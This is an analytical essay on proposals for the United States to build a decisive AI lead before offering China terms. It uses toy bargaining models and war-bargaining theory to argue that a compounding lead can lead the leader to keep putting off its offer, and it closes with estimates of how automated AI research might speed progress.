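# Why a growing AI lead may remove the leader's reason to offer a deal

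## The proposal to win the AI race first and offer terms afterwards

The United States has the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and China comes second. Some people who have shaped American thinking about advanced AI want the two countries to reach an agreement on it eventually, because very powerful systems could overturn the military balance or escape human control. They propose a win-first plan, in which the United States and its allies build a large lead before offering China terms.

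The leader in such a plan is the state, or bloc of states, with the most capable AI, and the rival is the trailing state that would receive the offer. In a deal, the rival accepts limits on its AI or stops competing, and in return it gets security guarantees, a share of AI's benefits, or limits on the leader.

People have talked about an AI race with China for years, but for most of that time it was unclear whether the winner would gain world power or just another market. In *counter considerations on ai arms races* (2025), a study for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz dates the change to 2024 and credits mainly two essays, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by Dario Amodei. A commission that advises Congress on China then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at nearly all mental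 work.

### Three versions of the offer

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published Situational Awareness in June 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than the best human scientists, to give whoever leads on it a decisive military advantage. He warns that China could still catch up by outbuilding the United States in power and data centres and by stealing American algorithms, so he argues that the United States must lock down its laboratories and stay ahead. He would have it offer "a deal to China and other adversaries" only once "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win." The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them, in return for their acceptance of nonproliferation and safety norms.

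Four months later Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He credits the name to a forthcoming RAND Corporation paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share in AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Its worst adversaries, increasingly isolated, would eventually do best to take "the same bargain as the rest of the world". They would "give up competing with democracies" to receive the benefits and "not fight a superior foe". If all goes well, Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand.

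In May 2026, Anthropic published its own version of the proposal, *2028*, which sketches one possible world in which America leads comfortably and another in which Chinese models are nearly level. Anthropic believes that tighter export controls and action against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It writes that democracies need such a lead to "achieve favorable terms with authoritarian states", which is the closest the paper comes to a promise to offer terms. Anthropic already supports safety talks with Chinese experts where possible, but it thinks the prospects "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage."

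*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) groups the two 2024 essays together as plans to get ahead and then press other states diplomatically into nonproliferation, as opposed to plans to shut down rival programmes by force. The grouping is fair, but Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic differ a good deal on when the pressing starts. Aschenbrenner would make the offer once victory can be forecast with certainty, some time before victory itself, while China could still do damage. Amodei doesn't pick a single moment. His coalition would make offers from early on, to friendlier countries first, and even a temporary advantage might be enough. Anthropic rejects the picture of a race with a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". This may well be the most realistic of the three views, but it also makes it hardest to say when anybody should stop and offer terms.

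Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic do not name an office or a procedure for deciding when to offer terms. Aschenbrenner writes "we", Amodei writes about a coalition, and Anthropic addresses American policymakers. None of them could make the offer themselves because, as Anthropic states elsewhere, only governments can negotiate international agreements. A future president would have to judge the lead sufficient and make the offer, and nothing in these texts binds that president to do so.

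The offers also differ on interference in China's politics, which Beijing would care about a great deal. Aschenbrenner promises noninterference. Amodei wants democracies to "win the information war" through AI channels that autocracies lack the technical means to block, and he imagines an AI adviser in every dissident's pocket. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, endorses Amodei's plan and spells out the sequence. China would get AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship so that citizens could build a movement for democratic reform. The Communist Party might accept Aschenbrenner's terms, but it would surely read Corr's as a plan for its removal. Anthropic lists no terms, only leverage over AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

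None of the three texts gives a date; each contains only a promise to act once some condition is met. Amodei's latest version, in an essay of June 2026, gives no date either. He describes a coalition that starts with like-minded democracies and gradually admits any country "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". The condition is now the applicant's conduct instead of the leader's lead, which is a real change because a country could in principle apply tomorrow. But one of the standards is to reject AI-powered repression, and Amodei says plainly that the coalition should contain and outcompete regimes that refuse.

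### Why supporters want the lead first

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both give safety as a reason for wanting a lead. Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very fast. He thinks developers may have to stop for perhaps six months during this period to make sure they can control what they have built. A country two years ahead could stop that long and keep its lead, but one two months ahead would end up four months behind. Anthropic makes a more everyday argument, that when Chinese models are close, American companies release products sooner and with less testing, and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

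The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it supports having a lead, not putting off negotiations. A government with a two-year lead could open talks immediately. The plan may also intensify the race. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024) that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly do the same. He predicted that both sides would then cut corners in what he calls a "suicide race", and that both would lose because nobody yet knows how to control AGI.

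Aschenbrenner also thinks that treaties between near-equals would break. He contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the Americans and the Soviets cut their arsenals substantially but kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built more would have gained little. He argues that agreements fare worse when they cut weapons to very low levels or when the technology is changing quickly, and he cites the naval treaties between the world wars. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one side could win through a secret crash programme. He calls this "breakout" and thinks it is too easy, and that each side's fear of the other attempting it would be enough to break the treaty.

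This seems to me the best reason for waiting, but LawAI, a legal research institute, makes an argument that points the other way. It compares the AI race to a footrace in which the winner gets a large prize and the loser is punished. A runner with a 9.5-mile lead has no reason to call off the race, but two runners on the starting line have a very good reason to, because neither knows who will win. The problem is that both arguments can be right. Rivals who are nearly even want an agreement but cannot trust each other to keep it. A large lead would let the leader enforce an agreement, but the leader would also have much less need for one.

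Supporters also expect a beaten rival to negotiate. Aschenbrenner writes that once Chinese leaders know they will not win, they will know that "their only option is to come to the table". He argues that the leader would want a deal too, to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. A game-theoretic model of an AI race in *IAEA Solution* (2022) gives the idea some support. In the model, a leader and a laggard start with different stocks of knowledge, and the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. But the result holds only when small, near-term advances in AI bring little benefit, which looks doubtful in 2026. By Anthropic's own account, Beijing is pushing AI into its economy and security services as fast as it can, and a country that benefits from each modest improvement has reason to keep making them even if it can never come first.

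Both essayists cite nuclear precedent. Amodei likens the offer he proposes to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, and Aschenbrenner points to the nonproliferation regime that followed. Those bargains were mainly with countries that didn't have the bomb. The Soviet Union, the actual rival, had the bomb by 1949 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fellow nuclear power.

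### What would make a lead decisive

A decisive lead is one so large that the rival can no longer catch up or resist. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority, in technology and other respects, great enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Amodei and Aschenbrenner do not use Bostrom's term, but Mateusz argues that they are talking about the same thing.

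I hesitate to go that far. "Robust military superiority", possibly temporary, is much less than world domination, and a state that could dominate the world completely would not need anyone's agreement. The win-first plan makes most sense when the lead falls short of Bostrom's standard. The lead must be large enough that the rival cannot hope to win, but small enough that the rival's consent is still worth concessions. Mateusz describes such leads, including one that would win a war but with heavy losses, and one that strengthens a country's negotiating position without letting it dictate terms.

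Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks it would. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles in their silos, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming warhead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems but still fail against one whose AI is slightly behind, particularly if military strength continues to depend on sheer numbers of drones and other weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "What does this decisive strategic advantage look like?" as an open research question.

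The closest historical case is the American atomic monopoly after 1945, but whether it gave the United States a decisive lead is disputed. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book led by KatjaGrace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry to the Germans, and that losing a few cities would probably have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can test this, but it should make us careful about assuming that a leader will recognise a decisive lead when it has one.

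### Three ways to measure a lead

Most people measure the lead by how many months ago the leader had what the rival has now. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Estimates of how long a lead would have to be to prove decisive vary widely. Kokotajlo (2019) considered leads of between 0.3 and 3 years. Aschenbrenner reasons from the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's. A lead measured in months therefore means little unless we also know how fast the technology is advancing.

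Measuring the lead as a ratio of capability takes the speed of progress into account. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's systems 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the rival's. With an eight-month lead and a doubling every year, the ratio is 2^(8/12), or about 1.6. With a doubling every four months, it is 2^(8/4), or 4. The table shows the ratios for other leads that these authors mention.

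| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Ratio if capability doubles yearly | Ratio if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Aschenbrenner's dangerously tight race | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 months | CAISI's estimate for spring 2026 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 12 months | Low end of Anthropic's target | 2 | 8 |
| 24 months | High end of Anthropic's target; Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" | 4 | 64 |
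| 36 months | Amodei's 2026 comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen | 8 | 512 |

The lag and the ratio can move in opposite directions. If the lag shrinks from eight months to six while the doubling time falls from twelve months to four, the ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.8. An official could then truthfully report either that China is catching up or that it is falling further behind. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving explains the effect with the Tour de France, where the distance between riders grows on a downhill stretch even though the time gap stays the same.

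Expressing a lead as a ratio also has a weakness, because capability has no natural unit. A model that scores twice as high as its rival on one test may score only 10% higher on another. Computing power can be measured in a standard unit, and in November 2025 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's total at ten times China's. A country can have ten times its rival's computing power and, at the same time, models that are eight months ahead.

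The third measure is share of world output. It matters because armies and factories run on output, and because a state with most of the world's production might not need to worry about what everyone else does together. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025) starts from an American share of about 25 percent. If growth speeds up everywhere at once, that is too little, because the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and grow faster than the United States. The leader needs more than half. Forethought thinks that it could get there: Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Eight times 25 percent is obviously impossible. The figure works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which goes from 1:3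 to 8:3.)

A lead in AI creates a much smaller gap in economic output than in capability. If two economies follow the same growth path eight months apart, the one ahead produces 2 percent more when growth is 3 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, which is within the range Aschenbrenner considers plausible, it produces 19 percent more. The same eight months could mean a fourfold gap in capability.

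A leader could pass Anthropic's 24-month mark, hold a 64-fold advantage in capability, and still account for only a quarter of the world economy. The win-first texts do not specify which of these measures determines whether it has decisively won, so a leader that would rather not make its offer yet can cite whichever one it still falls short on.

A more serious objection than the plan's vagueness is that the leader may never make the offer. If being ahead in AI speeds up the leader's further progress relative to the rival's, the lead compounds, and the leader can expect better terms next year than it could get today. The same will be true next year, so the leader will again have a reason to wait.

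## Why waiting another year can look better than offering now

The argument that the leader will keep putting off its offer has four premises:

1. The lead compounds, so the leader will be further ahead next year than it is now.
2. A bigger lead buys better terms.
3. Waiting another year costs the leader little.
4. Nothing obliges the leader to make its offer this year.

The four premises aren't specific to this year, so if all of them are true, they justify one delay after another. The leader can keep delaying without being greedy or dishonest. A president could sincerely intend to offer China a deal and still decide each January that the country would get a better one by waiting another year.

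### How strong the premises are

Whether AI leads compound in practice is an empirical question. The argument for waiting does not require compounding, since any lead that the leader expects to grow will improve its bargaining position. But the lead must last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* holds that leads on AI benchmarks flip monthly and give no lasting advantage. If that is right, the leader cannot count on being ahead next year and should settle while it can.

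The second premise sounds like common sense. A rival will accept any deal that is at least as good as what it could get without one, and the further it falls behind, the less that is. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported the argument that a US–China protocol on AI safety was possible only because the United States held the lead. (That is a reason to negotiate while ahead. It is no reason to wait until further ahead.)

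But the better the terms are for the leader, the less reason the rival has to keep the deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that could both pause their AI research. Each must pay to monitor the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster, and deterring it takes more and more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. If each country would expect half the control in an open race, they can sustain the pause until month 18.9. If the leader would expect 55 percent, the pause can last only until month 10.8, and at 60 percent, only until month 2.9. Gan's formulas imply that above about 62 percent the pause could not start.

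Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates mean little. The direction matters more because it suggests that a leader who waits for a larger share may get a deal that doesn't last. Aschenbrenner would reply that a leader far enough ahead could enforce the deal. Gan's leader can only restart its own research when it catches the rival cheating, which is much weaker enforcement. The second premise is therefore stronger when the leader can punish cheating than when it depends on the rival's continuing goodwill.

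The third premise determines how long a leader holds out. adambrown.info's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and international cooperation*, a set of notes on a 1998 article by the political scientist James Fearon, quotes his rule: "The lower a state's cost for noncooperation, the longer it will hold out". The leader's decision depends on how much it thinks it loses by not cooperating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two equally placed countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. They accelerate when both think the benefits of coming first exceed the risks of hurrying. If they think the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

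The fourth premise is true of the win-first plans because none of them sets a date. A leader that is free to choose when to sign also chooses the gap between the signatories. Studies of AI agreements tend to take the signing date as given. For example, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on this gap, but assumes it is about seven months.

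### "Decisively ahead" does not say when to stop

Aschenbrenner's condition for making the offer, that the United States will clearly and decisively win, sets no deadline. If the lead compounds, a country that meets the condition this year will meet it more easily next year, so it can postpone the offer indefinitely without breaking its word. Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028", but that is a date for gaining the lead, and it leaves open what democracies should do once they have it.

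The size of a leader's lead does not by itself determine whether to offer a deal now or wait. The leader has to compare how much another year would improve the terms with what could go wrong in the meantime. Someone waiting to sell a house until the price has gone up a lot faces a similar choice. The price may already have gone up a lot and still be rising, so the owner has to compare next year's likely rise with the cost of keeping the house for another year.

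The safety pause Aschenbrenner has in mind would also use up part of the lead that the offer depends on. After spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, a government could reasonably say that it was no longer decisively ahead and needed to rebuild its position before talking to anyone.

The moment that Aschenbrenner picks has another drawback. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on devices that would verify how AI chips behave, include a small model of when a state would join an AI treaty. They set the value of an equal treaty at 1. The value of racing is

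*value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning*,

where losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. A state then prefers the treaty as long as its chance of winning is below 74 percent.

Aarne and Petrie say that even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might plausibly join. That works only if we change their example, for instance by raising the chance of catastrophe above one in six. For a leader that is certain to win, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed one in three. So Aschenbrenner would have the United States make its offer when an equal treaty appeals to it least. His deal need not be equal, but for the leader to want it, the terms must strongly favor it or the leader must be very worried about catastrophe.

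### A toy example

The following example is this report's own. It is too simple to predict anything, but it shows whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

Suppose that the leader is now twice as powerful as the rival and that the ratio doubles every year. If the leader offers a deal when the ratio is *R*, it gets a share of *R*/(*R* + 1) of everything at stake and the rival gets the rest. Each year of waiting carries a chance *h* that the leader loses everything, through war, sabotage or an AI accident. A leader that plans to wait *t* years therefore expects

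(1 − *h*)^*t* × *R*/(*R* + 1), where *R* = 2 × 2^*t*.

With a yearly risk of 5 percent, for example, the leader has an 85.7 percent chance of getting through three years safely. Its share would then be 0.941, so its expected share is 0.857 × 0.941 = 0.807.

| Year of offer | Power ratio | Leader's share | Expected value if *h* = 5% | Highest *h* at which one more year still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
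| 0 (now) | 2:1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 16.7% |
| 1 | 4:1 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 8:1 | 0.889 | 0.802 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 16:1 | 0.941 | **0.807** | 2.9% |
| 4 | 32:1 | 0.970 | 0.790 | 1.5% |

If there is no risk, the leader never makes the offer, because its share is always a little higher the next year. If the risk is 5 percent, it offers in year 3. If the risk is above one in six, it offers at once.

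The last column follows the rule that waiting another year is better for the leader only if *h* is less than half the rival's current share. The rival's share is all the leader has left to gain, and the leader gains roughly half of it when the ratio doubles. In year 0 the rival would get a third, so the leader will accept a risk of up to a sixth. By year 4 the rival would get only 3 percent, so the leader will accept a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

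Faster growth often makes the leader offer sooner. A share can't exceed 1, so a leader that grows faster gets close to the maximum sooner and then has less reason to keep taking risks. If the ratio quadruples every year, the leader's share is 0.889 after one year and 0.970 after two, and with a 5 percent risk the leader offers in year 2 instead of year 3.

| Yearly risk | Offer if the ratio doubles yearly | Offer if it quadruples yearly |
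|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 0.1% | year 8 | year 5 |
| 1% | year 5 | year 3 |
| 5% | year 3 | year 2 |
| 20% | at once | year 1 |

The bottom row, where the risk is 20 percent, is an exception. The slower-growing leader settles immediately, but the faster-growing one waits because a single year's gain is large enough to justify the risk. Faster growth therefore delays the offer when the risk is high, but brings it forward when the risk is low.

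The example also assumes that the leader is indifferent to risk. LawAI includes risk aversion in its comparison with a footrace, and it matters here too. If the leader's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, so that each additional slice of the total adds less, then at a 5 percent risk it offers a deal in year 2 even when the ratio only doubles.

So a compounding lead can delay an offer for several years, but the leader will eventually make one if there is any constant risk, however small. The conclusion that the leader will *never* make an offer requires another assumption, and there are three obvious candidates.

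### If the leader sees no cost in waiting

A leader that sees no risk in waiting will keep waiting, but even a risk of one in a thousand a year is enough for it to make an offer in year 8. Impatience has the same effect. A leader that values a deal next year 3 percent less than the same deal this year would make an offer in year 3 even if waiting carried no risk. A president who wants to sign the deal before leaving office probably discounts a later deal by more than 3 percent a year.

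The risk could also shrink as the lead grows, since a stronger leader may be harder to attack or sabotage. Suppose the risk starts at 5 percent and halves every year. The rival's share also falls by about half every year, so the risk never outweighs what the leader still hopes to gain. This leader never offers a deal, although it runs a total risk of almost 10 percent. The condition for never offering is therefore somewhat weaker than it first appears, because the leader only has to believe that waiting gets safer at least as fast as the remaining gains shrink.

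The leader could easily be wrong that waiting is better. If officials put the yearly risk of disaster at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent, they will wait until year 5 instead of year 3, which raises the chance of a disaster before the offer from 14 percent to 23 percent. They would get little warning of their mistake, because even at the true rate, the chance of reaching year 5 without a disaster is better than three in four.

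Each delay improves the deal a leader could get, but a leader that waits forever never gets one. In the toy example it ends up with nothing, which is worse than offering on any date. A real leader would still benefit while it waited, by selling AI services, building up its armed forces and enjoying the influence that comes with being ahead. Waiting forever makes sense only if the lead itself already provides most of what a deal would add.

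### If the deal would stop the leader's growth

The toy example assumes that the total at stake stays the same. If the total instead grows every year, but a deal would fix it at its size on the day of signing, a leader that signs early gives up all the later growth.

With a 5 percent risk of disaster and growth of 3 percent a year, the leader offers in year 4, only one year later than before. With growth of 6 percent it never offers, because the total grows by more each year than the leader expects to lose through disaster. The threshold is about 5.3 percent. If growth is accelerating, it will eventually pass that threshold, and a leader that looks far enough ahead will not settle even while growth is still slow. The ceiling on the leader's share no longer matters, because the leader is getting a larger share of a growing total.

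This is a stronger reason for never offering than a supposed absence of risk, but it applies only to some deals. Aschenbrenner, for example, doesn't ask the United States to stop developing AI, and a leader that can keep growing after it signs doesn't lose that growth by signing early. The argument applies much better to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the version of the plan that Gan describes, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. A leader that expects explosive growth in those five years would give up a great deal by pausing.

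The risk is also unlikely to stay at 5 percent as growth speeds up. In Gan's calibration, an unrestrained 18-month sprint to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, when progress is fastest. I would not put much weight on these figures, which come from a scenario. But if they are even roughly right about the timing, the months when the leader has most to gain from waiting are also the most dangerous, and we can't tell from the growth premise alone whether the gain or the danger is larger.

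### If the leader no longer needs consent

In the cases so far, the leader wants a deal and is deciding when to ask for it. But it may instead become able to impose its terms, so that it has no need to ask. People who worry that the offer will never come often treat these two different situations as one.

Suppose that from year 3 onwards the leader could force the rival to accept its terms, but would lose 3 percent of everything at stake by doing so. The deal in the toy example would leave the rival 5.9 percent in that year. The leader keeps more by forcing the rival, so it never offers that deal. It would prefer the deal only if the rival's share were smaller than the loss from forcing it, as it would be if that loss were 10 percent.

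Even then, the leader might offer something. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so a state that knows exactly what its opponent would settle for prefers offering that much to fighting. On those assumptions, a rival with a one-in-three chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the total would need about 27 percent of the total to keep the peace. If its chance of winning were 1 in 33, 2.4 percent would be enough. The second arrangement could be called a deal, but it is much closer to an ultimatum. If the leader can win without losing anything, it has no reason to offer even that.

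In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls his proposed offer to China a deal, but he also writes that the United States must "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", which is an ultimatum. With a lead as decisive as he expects, the United States would no longer need to make concessions to get China's agreement. It therefore has to make the offer after its victory is certain but before it can easily impose its terms. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, so this period could be shorter than a treaty negotiation.

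A leader might also drift from one case into the other without deciding to. Fearon observes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that leaders in many wars don't seriously negotiate, but fight for a while to find out whether they can win outright or at least show the enemy that it must offer better terms. Waiting with a growing lead keeps the same two possibilities open, so an official can recommend another year's delay without saying which one the government hopes for.

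The difference matters to anyone who wants the leader to make an offer. A leader that is waiting for better terms will offer sooner if delay becomes riskier. In the toy example, raising the yearly risk from 1 percent to 5 percent brings the offer forward by two years. Such a leader will also respond to a more generous proposal from the rival. A leader that can impose its terms has no use for the proposal, and if delay becomes riskier it may impose them sooner. Beijing would be unable to tell the two leaders apart for years, since neither would be offering anything.

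### Why the rival cannot simply offer more today

In the toy example, waiting is worse for both sides than some deals they could make today. With a yearly risk of 5 percent, a leader that waits until year 3 expects to receive 80.7 percent of the total on average. If the disasters that threaten the leader would ruin the rival too, the rival expects only 5 percent, which is an 85.7 percent chance of receiving 5.9 percent. The two expectations add up to less than 100 percent because there is a 14 percent chance that both lose everything. Both would therefore do better with a deal today that gave the leader between 81 and 95 percent. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that a laggard could win over a reluctant leader by offering concessions.

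Such a bargain depends on the disaster hurting both sides. If the rival would gain whatever the leading country lost, for example by overtaking it, there would be no joint loss to avoid and no early deal that both preferred. The rival would also have to accept today the terms it expects to get once it is much weaker. Chinese leaders who think they will catch up have no reason to do that. Even if they were convinced they would fall further behind, they would need some assurance that the leading country would not demand the rest in a few years.

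*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses bargaining theory to address that last difficulty. It considers two states, one of which will soon have a better chance of winning a war. No court or police force stands above them, so the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its greater strength later. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the other side will accept without fighting. The rising state could offer everything in dispute today and still fail to reassure the other side, which expects those later demands. If the expected decline is large compared with the cost of war, the declining state prefers to fight now. Fearon stresses that it may do so to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear an attack.

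In Fearon's sense, the rising state is the one whose *relative* position is improving, which is the leader if its lead compounds. China is usually described as the rising power in world politics, but it could be making rapid progress in AI and still be the declining side in this sense.

Powell generalises the result. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides save by not fighting. For two patient states, the condition is

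Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the total that a war would destroy. If we treat the shares in the toy example as chances of winning, the leader's chance rises by 13 percentage points in the first year. The rival would then prefer war to waiting if the war would destroy less than about 12 percent of what is at stake. If the ratio quadruples every year, the figure is about 18 percent.

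A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so these figures do not predict one. But they show that the third premise is in tension with the first. The faster the lead grows, the more the rival can gain by acting early, and it may have less destructive preventive options than war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. In the toy example I kept the risk separate from the speed of growth, but faster growth would probably raise the risk too, which is another reason it might lead the leader to make the offer sooner.

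The same models predict that the rising side will be patient. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that rising states in Fearon's and Powell's work have an interest in keeping the peace while their power grows. This fits a leader that avoids both war and a settlement. But it is only a tendency, since Monteiro and Debs count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that went to war anyway.

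Fearon's argument also counts against the central promise of the win-first plan. Suppose the leader tells the rival today that it will receive a third of the benefits once the race is over. In year 3, the balance of power would entitle the rival to only about 6 percent, and nothing would stop the leader from offering just that. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The rival can believe that the president is sincere and still doubt that a later president, with a lead of 16 to 1, will give it five times as much as necessary.

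Monitoring would not remove the doubt. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspectors can establish whether a state has broken an agreement, but they cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as the balance of power changes. He adds that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones Washington is most likely to reject.

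In theory, a rising state could avoid this problem by giving up some of its future strength to reassure the other side, an option Chadefaux (2011) examines in *Bargaining over power*. If the two states in the model can divide their military resources as well as the disputed territory, they never go to war, however large the expected shift in power. Chadefaux cites real examples, including demilitarised zones and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For AI, the equivalent would be a deal over chips and data centres, or over the speed of research, in addition to a promise to share the benefits later.

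In Chadefaux's basic model, military resources are useful only for fighting, so a state loses no income when it gives them up. That is roughly true of missiles but plainly false of AI chips, which train both the AI models a country sells and those its armed forces use. Chadefaux lists this sort of overlap, domestic politics and the presence of third countries among the things that can leave a state with too much to lose from such a bargain. To make its promise believable, the leader would have to limit the growth of its own AI, and it will be very reluctant to do so if it expects that growth to speed up.

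## How automated research and economic growth could widen a lead

A leader has reason to expect its progress to speed up, because AI can take over part of the research that produces better AI and can enlarge the economy that pays for the chips. But the rival can use AI for both purposes too, so a leader that speeds up does not necessarily widen its lead.

### The research loop

AI developers use most of their research computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of it for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training runs. More chips allow more experiments, and some experiments lead to better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. By 2026, developers could match GPT-2, a model from 2019, with about 1/700 of the computing it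 originally took. Developers use the savings to train more capable models, which then do more of the research by writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. This leads to better algorithms sooner, which reduce the computing needed again.

The loop of AI improving AI need not accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. Economists call the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of research effort the return to research. Each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last if the return is above 1, and later if it is below 1.

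If the first doubling takes twelve months and progress at any moment is proportional to the effort put in, the next three doublings take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months with a return of 2, but 24, 48 and 96 months with a return of 0.5. With a low return, a machine able to design better machines would not set off an intelligence explosion even if it did all the research, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine "unquestionably" would.

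Nobody can observe the return directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. They think research effort, which includes staff and experimental computing, has roughly tripled each year. If efficiency has also tripled each year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1, which is the borderline. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, so the return could be below or above 1.

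| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return, if effort triples yearly | Rise in effort needed to keep up the pace after each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 | 6.5× |
| 2.5× | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 | 2.3× |
| 3× | Pretraining | 1.0 | 2.0× |
| 3.5× | All of training | 1.1 | 1.8× |
| 10× | All of training | 2.1 | 1.4× |

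Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now do a lot of further training after that stage, so the two estimates that cover all of training are more relevant, but one implies a return almost twice as high as the other.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason to distrust all of these figures. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may be better training data, and much of the rest may come from a few innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. AI researchers could not test such innovations properly without more chips, which makes an explosion look less likely. But Epoch AI also thinks some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which makes an explosion look more likely.

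Forecasts of what would follow full automation are correspondingly uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten. Forethought, which published the paper, does not expect progress over a whole year to be 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works. Even if progress became only three times faster, a leader that reached that speed a year before its rival would gain three years' worth of progress while the rival gained one.

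### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

Millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. The usual way to model this is a production function with a parameter, ρ, for how easily one input can replace another. If ρ is below zero, adding researchers without adding chips eventually stops helping. When researchers and chips have equal weight in the formula, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers can speed up progress by a factor of only

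2^(−1/ρ).

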